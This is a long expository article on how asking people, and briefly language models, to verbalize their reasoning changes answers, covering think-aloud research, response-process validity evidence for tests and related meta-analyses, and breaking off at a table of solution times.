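# Reactivity of verbalization: how asking for reasoning changes answers in people and models

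## What reactivity is and why it matters for tests

Psychologists use the word reactivity for any change in people's behavior that comes from measuring or observing them. Double and Birney (2019) note in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* that researchers have used measurement itself to get people to smoke less and exercise more. In the study of thinking, though, reactivity is mostly a nuisance. Researchers ask people to speak their thoughts while they solve a problem, and ask language models to write out their reasoning, because an answer alone reveals little about how it was produced. The request can change the answer, the time it takes or the process behind it, and in this setting reactivity means any such change.

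A person who multiplies 24 × 36 silently says only the answer, "864." In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) suggest the same problem as a warm-up for people who are about to think aloud. Their example of typical speech is a series of fragments: "carry the 2," "fourteen," "one forty four," "let's see," "seven twenty." A listener can reconstruct the method from these fragments. The person multiplied 24 by 6, carrying a 2, to get 144, then multiplied 24 by 30 to get 720, and added the two to get 864.

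If the researcher also asks for a reason for each step, the fragments might turn into sentences, such as "I split 36 into 30 and 6, because I can multiply by each part and add the results." The speaker has to compose that sentence for the listener, since the multiplication doesn't require it. The speaker may also choose a method with the listener in mind. Someone who would silently have noticed that 24 is one less than 25, and subtracted 36 from 900, might instead use the method from school because it is easier to defend, though both methods give 864.

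Thinking aloud means saying whatever comes to mind during a task, without being asked to describe or explain it. Directed verbalization means answering aloud a request for particular content, such as descriptions, reasons or explanations. A silent control is a comparison in which a separate group, or the same people, do the task without being asked to speak. Ericsson and Simon, whose procedures most think-aloud research follows, hold that thinking aloud under proper instructions does not change the sequence of thoughts, while describing and explaining often change performance, mostly for the better. Other psychologists doubt that instructions alone can guarantee that the sequence stays the same.

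### Why test developers ask how an answer came about

The disagreement matters to people who build tests. Jacqueline Leighton, an educational psychologist, discusses a multiple-choice item about cupcakes in a chapter of *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (edited by Ercikan and Pellegrino, 2017). A recipe takes 2½ cups of cocoa to serve 4 people, and the student has to say how many cups will serve 60 children: 10, 15, 24 or 37.5. The obvious method is to work out that 60 children need 15 batches and multiply 15 by 2½. But a student could also reason that 15 batches at more than 2 cups each need more than 30 cups, and pick the only option that large. Another could guess that so many children need the largest amount. All three would get the mark, and the scorer couldn't tell from the answer which method each student used.

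If a test is supposed to measure problem solving, its developer needs some reason to believe that most correct answers come from problem solving. Evidence that test-takers reach their answers by the kind of thinking the developer wants to measure is called response-process evidence. NAGB's *Evidence based on Response Processes*, a slide from the board that oversees a national school assessment in the United States, gives the example of a test of higher-order thinking, whose developers would have to show that people answering it do more than recall something.

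This demand became formal fairly recently. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* are the joint guidelines of the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. According to *Validity evidence based on response processes* (Padilla and Benítez, 2014), the 1999 edition was the first to treat response processes explicitly as a source of validity evidence, meaning evidence for a proposed reading of the scores. The 2014 edition lists them alongside test content, relations to other variables, internal structure and the consequences of testing (Bostic, 2021, *Think Alouds*). A joint committee has been revising that edition.

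Some tests need this evidence more than others. Bostic quotes a passage from the 2014 *Standards* which allows that a test may be concerned only with whether the student solved the problem, not with which of several methods the student used. Switching from one sound method to another does little harm to such a test. Padilla and Benítez regard the evidence as critical when the case for a test rests on a claim about thinking, such as that examinees carry out the mental operations in the test's specifications, or that different groups use the same processes to answer the items. They cite Castillo and Padilla (2012), who interviewed people about their answers to a questionnaire on family support. The interviews did not support the assumption that people living alone and people living with others used the same psychological processes, so the same score could mean somewhat different things in the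 two groups.

Ercikan and Pellegrino go further and argue that the other kinds of evidence have questionable value without support from response processes. However, Padilla and Benítez cite a 2007 review by Cizek, Rosenberg and Koons in which only 1.8% of the validity papers covered response processes.

Besides talk, developers can get such evidence from eye movements, response times and logs of clicks. For the Massachusetts Adult Proficiency Tests, a statewide assessment in basic education, Sireci and colleagues used response times to check whether examinees were guessing without reading the items, and could largely rule that out. Examinees were not asked to speak, so such a request could not have altered their answers. But response times reveal little about how examinees solve an item. A student who spends forty seconds on the cupcake item has probably read it, but could have either multiplied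 or eliminated options, and the developer more or less has to ask to find out which.

### Evidence from one condition, scores from another

Think-alouds take place in conditions quite unlike an exam. Bostic describes a one-on-one interview in a quiet place, usually outside the classroom, with a recorder running. Leighton adds rules that follow from Ericsson and Simon's procedure. The student talks while solving the item, and if the student falls silent for more than ten seconds, the interviewer says "keep talking," which is essentially the only prompt allowed. Afterwards, at least two raters compare the transcript with a model of how the student ought to proceed. The model for the cupcake item has five steps: identify the problem, identify what is known, make a plan, carry it out, and verify the answer. In one scheme Leighton describes, the raters give each step 0, 1 or 2 points for how well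 the student's words fit it. This work takes so much labor that samples tend to be small.

The exam scores may come from a whole year group working in rooms where talking is forbidden, and no developer could have them all think aloud. The developer therefore has to generalize from the few students who did. If those students multiplied batches by cups, the developer infers that a correct answer in the exam reflects the same method. This inference holds only if talking did not change how the students thought. A student might eliminate options in the exam but do the arithmetic in full when an adult is listening. The raters would correctly award full points on every step, but the developer would draw a false conclusion about the exam.

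Looser interviewing weakens the inference further. In *Think-aloud Interviews and Cognitive Labs*, Leighton and Lehman distinguish think-aloud interviews, used to study problem solving, from cognitive labs, used to study comprehension. An interviewer studying comprehension can reasonably ask a student, "what did you mean by this?" In her chapter, Leighton complains that researchers often run this kind of interview, asking questions afterward, and believe they are measuring problem solving as Ericsson and Simon recommended. In the terms used above, much of what developers call a think-aloud is partly directed verbalization.

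Comparing one way of talking with another also reveals little about whether talking itself changes performance. Bostic describes a study in which he and his colleagues had third-graders solve mathematics problems aloud in pairs during an ordinary lesson, and compared them with similar children in one-on-one interviews. Performance and strategies were similar, which suggests that the interview setting made little difference, but both groups were talking. *Talk it out* (2025) compared ten biomedical students on a verbal selection test, five speaking as they worked and five reporting afterwards. The first group scored higher. Speaking may have helped them, the prospect of having to report may have hurt the others, or the stronger students may have landed in one group by chance, which can easily happen with groups of five. The comparison doesn't show what any of them would have scored in silence.

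### Reactivity and veridicality

In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) distinguish two ways a verbal protocol (the record of what a person said) can mislead. A protocol is reactive if verbalizing changed the process under study, and nonveridical if it does not accurately reflect the process that took place. Veridicality can fail by omission, when the speaker leaves thoughts out, or by commission, when the speaker reports thoughts that never occurred. Russo and colleagues usually consider commission more serious, because an analyst will treat the invented thoughts as real data.

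The student who does the cupcake arithmetic in full for the interviewer's benefit gives an accurate but reactive report. It correctly describes how the student solved the problem in the interview, but the student would have solved it differently in the exam.

Conversely, a report can be wrong without any reactivity. Suppose a student answers an item silently, by elimination, without knowing that she will be questioned afterward. When the interviewer asks how she did it, she replies, "I solved the problem by setting up an equation and solving for the unknown." Leighton uses that sentence to illustrate how a report after the fact may give the student's theory of what she did. Her report is wrong, but the request for it cannot have changed an answer she had already given. Russo and colleagues note in a footnote that most of a protocol might be highly inaccurate while accuracy on the task stays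 the same.

Test developers therefore need separate evidence on reactivity and veridicality. Students who talk may score the same as silent ones but describe their thinking incorrectly, or they may describe it correctly but think differently from silent students. Russo and colleagues would check for reactivity first, because there is little point in asking whether a report accurately describes a process that reporting has already changed. Reactivity is also much easier to check. Researchers can compare a talking group with a silent control on ordinary measures, whereas Russo and colleagues call testing veridicality "nearly impossible" without a second record of the same thinking, such as eye movements.

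The two failures may also trade off. Russo and colleagues suggest that a person whose task leaves little attention for talking can either take attention away from the task, which risks reactivity, or stop talking for a while, which leaves the report incomplete. An interviewer who insists on unbroken speech may therefore get a more complete report but disturb the person's thinking more.

Asking for verbalization can change the accuracy of answers, the time taken to reach them and the process used. Double and Birney call an improvement in accuracy positive reactivity and a decline negative reactivity. Russo and colleagues consider changes in accuracy particularly important because they reflect a fundamental change in the process. They found changes in accuracy on two of the four tasks in their experiment.

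They worry less about time, since few theories in psychology predict exactly how long a task should take. For a test with a time limit, this seems too relaxed. If talking slows a student down on each item, the student finishes fewer items and scores lower, even when the thinking on each item is unchanged. Russo and colleagues review an older study by Fryer (1941), in which people who verbalized solved fewer problems in a fixed period. It is unclear from the result whether they worked more slowly or made more errors.

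A change of process is the hardest to detect, because it may not affect either of the other measures. In a consumer-choice experiment by Biehal and Chakravarti (1989), cited by Russo and colleagues, people who verbalized chose the same alternatives as people who stayed silent, but organized their choices more around product attributes and less around brands. Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual results. If ten students in a hundred go from wrong to right and ten others go from right to wrong, the average stays the same even though a fifth of the students have changed their result.

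The silent control is also debatable. Russo and colleagues define reactivity as a departure from silent work in the laboratory, but they leave open whether such work resembles problem solving elsewhere. People who know that others will hear their mistakes may try harder, which might be closer to how they behave when something is at stake. The baseline is easier to choose for tests than for most research because candidates work in silence. But a silent control removes only the effect of talking, and a volunteer working silently for a researcher is not under the same pressure as a candidate for a university place.

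### Language models

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text as its input.

A model asked only for 24 × 36 may answer "864." This is a direct answer, one with no written reasoning before it, and it takes the place of the silent control. If asked to work step by step, the model may first write that 6 × 24 is 144 and 30 × 24 is 720. Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, and a reasoning trace is the text of one instance of it. Researchers usually speak of a reasoning trace's faithfulness rather than its veridicality.

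An evaluator who reads traces to explain scores from a model's direct answers is in the test developer's position. A trace might be faithful to how the model reached 864 after writing out the two products and still be a poor guide to how it reaches 864 without writing them out. The comparison with people is not exact. A person who stops talking in the middle of a multiplication can continue silently with 144 still in mind, but the model has the written "144" as input for every later token and has to compute a direct answer without that input.

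## How putting thoughts into words can change human thinking

Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head has to remember 144 while working out 720. Saying "144" aloud at that point seems harmless, and *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) gives the best-known theory of why it should be. The paper describes thinking as a sequence of states, each consisting of the few things a person is attending to. Short-term memory holds these things, but it has room for perhaps four familiar units at once, and new ones push out old ones. Long-term memory holds vastly more, but a person must bring information from it into short-term memory before reporting it.

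### From attention to speech

According to this theory, a person who voices a thought first attends to some information, puts it into words if necessary, and then says it. The listener hears this information but not the operations that produced it. An adult who adds 3 and 4 retrieves the 7 directly from long-term memory, so has no intermediate steps to report. A longer calculation gives the person more to report because its intermediate results pass through short-term memory.

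Requests to verbalize differ in how much work they add between attending and speaking. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels:

- Level 1 is saying what is already in words, such as a carried "3" that the person is silently repeating. They predict that this changes neither the sequence of thoughts nor the speed of work.
- Level 2 is finding words for something the person is attending to in another form, such as a shape or a mental image. This takes time and some attention, so the person may work more slowly and leave things out, but the sequence of thoughts should stay largely the same.
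- Level 3 is selecting, inferring or explaining before speaking. Drivers who have to report every traffic hazard must check what they see against their idea of a hazard. People who have to give reasons may need to come up with ones that hadn't occurred to them. They then attend to information they would otherwise have ignored, which can change their next thought and eventually their answer.

Thinking aloud covers Levels 1 and 2. Directed verbalization is usually Level 3, but Ericsson and Simon expect it to have little effect when people are asked for information they would attend to anyway.

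If the new information is what changes thinking, it shouldn't matter whether people speak. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment by Wilder and Harvey (1971) with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs. Some participants stated a reason for each move aloud, while others stated it silently. Both groups needed fewer moves than a control group, and they did not differ from each other. This fits the theory, since the silent group also had to think of reasons.

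### One puzzle at three levels

Raven's Progressive Matrices is a reasoning test made of picture puzzles. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom right one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from a set of options. Suppose every row has a circle, a square and a triangle in some order, and the figures contain one bar in the first column, two in the second and three in the third. The bottom row begins with a triangle and a circle, so the answer is a square with three bars. The options also include a square with two bars.

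A test-taker who is already counting bars in her head can say "one, two, three" aloud without attending to anything new, which is Level 1 verbalization. But very little of the puzzle is in words, so an observer would hear only a few numbers.

At Level 2 she also names the shapes she is looking at: "triangle, circle, so square, three." Naming them is an extra step, so she may take a little longer, but she was already attending to the shapes and should reach the same answer.

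Now suppose she has noticed only that the row needs a square, and is about to choose the one with two bars. The examiner asks her to explain why her choice is better than the other options. To answer, she has to compare the two squares, which draws her attention to the bars. She checks the columns and changes her answer. This is Level 3 verbalization, and she would have got the item wrong if she had worked in silence. Explaining could also do harm if someone saw the right answer at a glance but then talked herself into a rule that was easier to state.

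Thinking aloud may affect people differently on easy and hard items. Ericsson and Simon describe how Sokolov (1972) recorded electrical activity in the speech organs while people silently worked on Raven's items. The activity increased with difficulty. Sokolov concluded that people solved simple items mostly by eye, but used words for some features of the figures in harder ones. Someone thinking aloud would therefore have to put more thoughts that weren't already verbal into words on the easy items.

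### When the theory predicts trouble

Even plain thinking aloud carries some risk when a task puts a heavy load on memory. Someone adding three three-digit numbers must keep rehearsing the digits from the finished columns, and can forget them after a few seconds of other mental work. Russo and colleagues quote a warning from Ericsson and Simon's 1984 book that attending to items long enough to voice them would disrupt such tasks. In their 1980 paper, Ericsson and Simon mention a milder outcome, in which people under load stop talking.

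Putting pictures into words takes time, and a request to describe or explain them may also lead people to use a different strategy. *Theoretical Implications from Protocol Analysis on Testing and Measurement* (Ericsson, 1987) discusses a study by Just and Carpenter (1985) of a spatial test in which people judge whether two drawings could show the same lettered cube. Most participants rotated the cube mentally, but one high scorer instead memorized and compared descriptions, such as "the bottom of the H is above the top of the E." An examiner's request for a description might push someone from rotation to this verbal method, and their score would then no longer measure mental rotation.

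As a skill becomes automatic with practice, its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner. Ericsson and Simon expect thinking aloud in such cases to be incomplete but harmless. Asking for explanations is riskier. In an unpublished study they cite (Baranowski, 1975), clinical psychologists made a series of judgments twice, and the second time some of them had to talk and answer questions about particular cases. These psychologists took two or three times as long as those who worked silently, and they seem to have weighed the evidence differently from the first time.

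Some thoughts also follow one another too quickly to say aloud. In such cases, Ericsson recommends asking for a report immediately after the task, and expects the report to be fairly complete if the task takes about 5 to 30 seconds.

### Whether people know why they gave an answer

Another problem with asking for reasons is that the reasons people give may not be accurate, which is a matter of veridicality more than reactivity. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In one of their studies, they showed passersby four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone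 denied that it had mattered.

They also drew on an experiment by Maier (1931), who hung two cords and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Some participants had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help people solve the problem. All of them said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

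Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer "why" questions from general theories about what causes what. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had participants read a job application in which five details varied, including whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her and said afterward how much each detail had influenced them. Observers who had not read the application estimated how such details would affect a rating. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' reports had little relation to the real effects (correlations between −.31 and .14). Their reports were accurate for intelligence (.94), but the observers were just as accurate (.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report is no evidence of introspection if an outsider could have given it. This seems a sensible standard, although the correlations compare group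 averages for only five details and don't show what any one participant knew.

Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these studies asked for information people had never attended to. A shopper who never thought about position has no memory of its influence, and so is likely to guess when asked. Some studies asked people how they would have reacted under other conditions, which nobody could answer by remembering their own thoughts. Ericsson and Simon also pointed out that in Maier's experiment, everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps did mention the hint. However, some people credited the useless twirling, which raises some doubt about whether the others remembered the hint's effect or inferred it.

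They also objected that the questions usually came too late. This objection is less convincing, because Nisbett and Wilson write that participants often had to answer within seconds.

The two sides partly agree. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often report intermediate results, which is what Ericsson and Simon expect them to report. Ericsson agrees that some explanations are mere speculation. For example, people asked to name a word beginning with "a" often say "apple," and many report that it just came to them. If pressed, they may suggest that they learned the association with the alphabet. Ericsson would trust this explanation no more than their speculation about why somebody else said "apple."

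Reports of intermediate steps can be much more accurate. Ericsson describes an experiment by Hamilton and Sanford (1978) in which people judged whether two letters were in alphabetical order. On some trials they said the answer had come directly, and on others they reported running through part of the alphabet, such as "LMNO" for M and O. When they reported running through letters, response times rose in proportion to the number of letters retrieved, at roughly the speed at which people recite the alphabet. The distance between the letters made no difference when people said the answer had come directly. Observers with only a general theory of how people compare letters could hardly have predicted on which trials people would run through the alphabet.

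A test developer can therefore put some trust in a student who says "fifteen batches" while working on the cupcake item. Her talk is much less likely to reveal that she favored an option because it came last. Asking her why she chose it may produce only a plausible theory, and if she is asked before she has settled on an answer, the question may lead her to compare options she would have ignored.

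### Speaking to oneself and speaking to a listener

In their 1998 article, Ericsson and Simon restated their distinction using terms from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Vygotsky contrasted inner speech, the fragmentary form a person's own thinking takes, with social speech, which other people have to understand. Ericsson and Simon were responding to Smagorinsky, who had argued that turning thoughts into speech takes thinking to a new level of articulation. They agreed that this happens when people describe or explain their thinking to somebody. The speaker has to unpack a compressed thought, make clear what "it" or "that one" refers to, check whether the result makes sense, and correct it if not. They argue that these demands also push people toward more orderly methods. People who are just thinking aloud do little of this, and rarely correct even their slips of the tongue.

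The comparison with Vygotsky suggests that the audience matters, since someone told to think aloud may still start explaining if a teacher is sitting opposite. Ericsson notes that some students confuse thinking aloud with solving a problem at the blackboard in front of the class. He quotes an instruction that Krutetskii used in research on mathematical problem solving: "Pretend there is no one here but yourself." The level of verbalization therefore depends on how the speaker understands the request as well as on its wording. Vygotsky's work is not independent evidence for the theory, though, because as far as Ericsson and Simon know, he never tried to elicit inner speech from adults.

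### Can the theory be wrong?

If the level depends partly on what goes on in the speaker's head, a researcher might try to infer it from the results. Ericsson and Simon come close to allowing this in their 1980 paper. They write that the effect of a request depends on how the person does the task, and that the size of the effect can be a clue to how the person did it. But a researcher who reasons only in this way can explain every possible result. If explaining changes the answers, the researcher can conclude that people attended to something new, and if it doesn't, that they were already attending to it.

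Some of Ericsson and Simon's interpretations are open to this objection. Brehmer (1974) had people describe the rule behind each of their predictions and found no effect. Ericsson and Simon suggest that these people were probably already working out the relevant number consciously, but concede that there was little evidence of what people say in such tasks when they talk freely. In the 1998 article, they reject Smagorinsky's examples of altered thinking because the transcripts contained descriptions and explanations, and then count the alteration as indirect support for their distinction.

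The prediction about speed has also shifted somewhat. In 1980 Ericsson and Simon said that voicing information already in words would not slow people down. In 1987 Ericsson wrote that slower work follows from the model because speaking takes time. His evidence was a finding with Deffner that talkers and silent participants took equally long once the time spent speaking was subtracted.

In the revised edition of *Protocol Analysis*, Ericsson and Simon (1993) reviewed newer evidence on how verbal reports affect thinking. By their count, they discussed about 30 additional studies, with results consistent with their theory. How strongly these results support the theory depends on how they classified the studies, because the argument is circular if the scores influenced the classification. Researchers can avoid this by classifying each study by its instructions, which are on record before anyone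 sees the scores, as a later meta-analysis did. They can also have a few people think aloud freely to find out what people normally attend to, and then predict which requests will add to it.

Russo and colleagues predicted in advance, from Ericsson and Simon's theory, that thinking aloud would not affect accuracy on anagrams or on choices between two gambles. They considered mental addition vulnerable because of its memory load, and Raven's matrices because people have to put pictures into words. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points in addition and did not reliably change on anagrams, but it rose by 20 points on the gambles, contrary to the prediction. Accuracy on Raven's did not reliably change either, but this hardly counts against Ericsson and Simon, who expect the search for words to slow people down without changing their answers.

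The gain on the gambles is harder to explain. A typical problem offered a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30, and participants had to choose the one with the higher expected payoff. Perhaps talking led them to multiply instead of estimate, and so to attend to something new. But the instructions asked them only to think aloud, so the theory gave no reason to expect this beforehand. Only six people worked in each condition, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

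## What experiments show about thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon's theory, proposed in 1980, predicts that thinking aloud does not change performance but that directed verbalization often does. At the time, several experiments had already shown the effect of directed verbalization, but only a handful suggested that thinking aloud has none. Fox, Ericsson and Best tested both predictions in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis pooling the results of many experiments.

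Fox and colleagues analyzed 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared performance while speaking with performance in a matching silent condition. They separated thinking aloud from procedures that required people to describe or explain their thoughts and actions. They expressed the effect of thinking aloud as a correlation (r) between speaking and performance. An r of zero means people do equally well either way, and a negative r means they do worse when they speak.

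The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the two groups are the same size, people thinking aloud would score about 0.06 standard deviations lower than people working silently, or 0.9 points on a typical IQ scale. The result held when Fox and colleagues accounted for whether the task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain did significantly better than their silent controls. All the procedures tended to make people slower.

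If all 3,500 people had taken part in a single comparison of thinking aloud with silence, the 95% margin of error on the 0.9 points would be about one point either way. The real margin is probably wider, because the total seems to include people who described or explained their thinking and the studies used different tasks.

Ericsson was testing his own theory, but he and his colleagues sorted the studies by procedure, which made it harder to fit them to the theory. Researchers may also have used different tasks when asking people to explain their reasoning than when asking them to think aloud, and this problem is harder to resolve. If they asked for explanations mainly on puzzles where brief reflection helps, some of the difference between explaining and thinking aloud is due to the puzzles.

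### What an average near zero leaves open

The meta-analysis shows that thinking aloud makes little difference on average across the tasks that researchers happened to study, but a test developer wants to know its effect on one task. If talking raised scores by 11 points in one study and did nothing in the other 93, the simple average across all 94 would rise by only about 0.1 points. Gains on some tasks can also cancel losses on others.

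In the experiment by Russo and colleagues, the 20-point gain on the gambles offset the 14-point loss on mental addition, and they found no significant difference between talking and silence when they combined all four tasks. Adjusting for whether a task is visual would probably not have revealed these opposite effects, since the gambles and the additions both consist of arithmetic.

The gain on the gambles matters most because the theory did not predict it. The experimenters' prompting is unlikely to explain the gain, since they said "Please tell me what you are thinking" only about once every 50 problems.

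The evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. Twenty-four students each did all four tasks, one per session, and used a different way of reporting for each. Each combination of task and method therefore had six students, who solved 45 problems each. A 20-point difference would be very unlikely by chance if the 270 answers in each combination were independent, but six students who happen to be good at multiplication will all tend to score well. Because each student did every task, the analysis could adjust for overall ability. It could not separate a student's talent for one task from the effect of talking, because each student did that task in only one condition. If students' accuracy on the gambles had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, two groups of six would differ by 7 points or more about a third of the time, even if talking had no effect.

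The students may also have been doing more than thinking aloud. On the first day, all of them practiced every method of reporting, including one in which they watched a replay of their eye movements and explained why they had looked where they did. Students who learned from this that the researchers were interested in reasons might have kept looking for reasons later. Russo and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy before and after the session that used this method (75.6% and 74.9%), but they accept that this cannot rule out an effect of the first day's practice. But the silent controls had the same practice, so it would explain the gain only if it affected people more when they were talking.

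Russo and colleagues found that thinking aloud improved performance on the gambles. If this result holds up, it is an exception to Ericsson and Simon's theory, but it needs a larger replication.

Raven's matrices were the only task on which thinking aloud did not reliably change accuracy or time, although they had seemed likely to be affected. Russo and colleagues concluded that the theory did not predict these effects well enough, and recommended that researchers include a silent control in each study. Enough of these comparisons would eventually produce a list of tasks on which thinking aloud is harmless.

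### Older adults and Raven's matrices

The effect of thinking aloud can depend on the person as well as the task. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, gave 30 younger and 31 older adults a short form of Raven's matrices. Thinking aloud did not help the younger adults, as Russo and colleagues had found with students, but it raised the older adults' scores by 0.73 standard deviations, or about 11 points on an IQ scale. In a second experiment with 30 older adults, whose average age was 73, the gain was 0.92 standard deviations, or almost 14 points.

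These samples are small. If half of the older adults in each experiment thought aloud, the two results together are compatible with a true gain of about 5 to 20 points. Even a gain of about 5 points is several times the average effect in the meta-analysis. Fox was also the first author of the meta-analysis.

It is unclear why the older adults improved. According to Double and Birney, thinking aloud did not affect how well these adults learned pairs of items, compared drawings of cubes or multiplied in their heads. If talking had made them try harder, they should have done better on these tasks too. If the benefit came from putting pictures into words, one might expect some gain in comparing the cubes. Fox and Charness suspected that talking helped older adults ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this when they tested it.

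Raven's matrices may be unusually sensitive to any request that makes people monitor themselves. Double and Birney had people rate their confidence after each Raven's item, and these people scored higher than a control group who gave no ratings. In a later experiment with older adults, the ratings helped people who were confident of their reasoning ability and hurt people who were not. But Double and Birney also describe two studies of managers, only one of which asked for ratings, and the managers in that study did worse on Raven's.

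A gain of 11 points in ten minutes is mostly a reason for testers to be cautious, because publishers calculate average scores from people who take the test silently. A 73-year-old who thinks aloud could look much more able than people of the same age who were tested silently, and comparing old and young people who all think aloud would understate the age difference found in silent testing. The transcripts would also be weak evidence of how older adults usually solve the items, because people who score this much higher are probably doing something differently.

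### Reading, writing and learning a language

Most of the tasks so far involve numbers, shapes or single words. Someone who reads or writes while thinking aloud has to use language for both the task and the report, so thinking aloud might interfere more. In *The Think-Aloud Controversy in Second Language Research*, Bowles (2010) meta-analyzed studies in which people did verbal tasks in a second language.

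Bowles combined 14 studies in *The Think-Aloud Controversy in Second-Language Research*, according to a review by Jakobsen (2012). The effects of thinking aloud were weak overall, and most were not statistically reliable. The only consistent effect was that people took longer when they gave what Bowles calls metacognitive reports, which include explanations or justifications. Thinking aloud also slowed reading and hindered writing, although few of the studies had results on writing.

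The lack of reliable effects is weak evidence that talking is harmless. Bowles divided the 14 studies by the type of report, the language people spoke in, the type of task and the learners' proficiency, which leaves very few studies for any one combination. Jakobsen's 2003 experiment on translation, by contrast, found that thinking aloud slowed translators down and made their processing of the text worse. Translators have to keep a sentence in one language in mind while composing it in another, so they may have little attention to spare for talking.

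Bowles also reviewed ten experiments on plain thinking aloud that Ericsson and Simon had not discussed in 1993. Nearly all used nonverbal tasks or single words. Six found that people worked more slowly when thinking aloud. Only one found a change in accuracy, with two groups doing worse and one doing better. These results fit the meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues, which appeared a year later.

In *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, Godfroid and Spino (2015) had advanced learners of English read short texts containing invented words. Twenty-eight learners thought aloud, 28 read while a device tracked their eyes, and 46 read silently without the device, a larger control group than in most experiments. Thinking aloud did not affect how well the learners understood the texts. It slightly improved their recognition of the invented words afterward, perhaps because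 saying a strange word makes it easier to remember. The evidence on whether eye tracking affected word recognition was mixed, so developers who switch to it to avoid reactivity should check its effects too.

Researchers also use the name "think-aloud" for procedures that differ from Ericsson and Simon's. In *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes*, van den Broek (2026) notes that reading studies differ in how often they ask for a response, what prompts they give and whether readers may say whatever they like. In the studies he describes from his own laboratory, readers stop after every sentence to give their thoughts. Stopping that often gives them time to connect each sentence to the ones before, which they might not do when reading at normal speed.

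Asking for explanations could account for some of the larger gains in reading. McClintock, Pesco and Martin-Chang (2014), in *Thinking Aloud*, tested 12 children with a language impairment and 12 without. In one condition the children followed a story without interruption, and in the other they put their understanding into words as it went along. Both groups answered more comprehension questions correctly when they verbalized. The researchers hoped the procedure would improve comprehension, and it seems to have. But telling children to verbalize their understanding is close to asking for an explanation, so the result is weak evidence about children who merely voice their thoughts.

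### How much a null result can rule out

Godfroid and Spino subtitled their paper "Absence of Evidence Is Not Evidence of Absence," and the warning applies to much of this research. An ordinary significance test checks whether a difference is too large to put down to chance. A small study will often find no significant difference even when thinking aloud has a considerable effect. To show that thinking aloud makes no meaningful difference, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say three IQ points in either direction, and check whether their data rule out anything larger.

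*Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used a ten-item verbal reflection test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. One item asks what place you would be in if you were running a race and passed the person in second place. Many people think of first place, but the answer is second. The paper's two studies included 201 people, but only the first study had a control group that worked silently. That study had 99 participants, recruited on an American university campus, and 47 of them thought aloud.

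The instructions closely followed Ericsson and Simon, and Ericsson had advised on them. Participants were to say everything they were thinking, without planning or explaining it, and to act as if alone in the room. Byrd and colleagues found no effect on the number of correct answers or tempting wrong ones. But with groups of this size, a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations, or six IQ points, would reach significance only about half the time. The study therefore makes a large disruption unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

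The two groups may also have been more alike than intended. After each answer, participants in both groups had to say whether the tempting answer had occurred to them. That question might have alerted silent participants to the traps and led them to check their answers more carefully. However, there is no sign that people learned much from the questions, since performance declined slightly during the test.

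The recordings provided response-process evidence about the test, which is scored on the assumption that correct answers come from reflection and tempting wrong ones from a lack of it. Raters counted an answer as reflective if the person reconsidered it or gave a reason for it. By this standard, about 20% of the correct answers in the first study came without reflection, compared with almost a third in the second, in which 102 people thought aloud online. Some of these people may have reflected without saying so, and the raters would have missed it.

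These percentages may not apply to people who take the test silently. The two groups in the first study could have scored the same even if the talkers reflected more often. Both groups answered the question about the tempting answer, so it offers a partial check, although their reports could be wrong. If thinking aloud makes people reflect more, the talkers might report considering the wrong answer more or less often than the silent group.

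A small study of X-ray reading suggests that thinking aloud can change how people search without detectably changing their accuracy. In *Does the Thinking Aloud Condition Affect the Search for Pulmonary Nodules?* (2012), Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues had seven academics look for small growths on 30 chest X-rays, once silently and once while thinking aloud. Their accuracy did not differ significantly, but when they thought aloud, they took longer to look at a growth for the first time, and that first look was shorter. Littlefair and colleagues concluded that talking has little effect on performance apart from prolonging the task, but seven readers are too few to establish that.

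MeasuringU, a consultancy that studies how easily people can use websites and software, reviewed five published comparisons of silent sessions with sessions in which people thought aloud in front of a moderator. Only two reported the most basic outcome, how many participants completed their tasks, and neither found a difference.

### Speed

The evidence on speed is more consistent. Fox and colleagues found that people took longer with every kind of verbal report, and Russo and colleagues found that students took longer on all four tasks. The table gives the students' average times on correctly solved problems. Its last column shows how many problems a person could solve in ten minutes at each pace.

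| Task | Silent | Thinking aloud | Extra time | Solved in ten minutes, silent and aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | 14.2 s | 20.4 s | 44% | 42 and 29 |
| Gambles | 33.8 s | 41.2 s | 22% | 18 and 15 |
| Mental addition | 14.8 s | 15.9 s | 7% | 41 and 38 |
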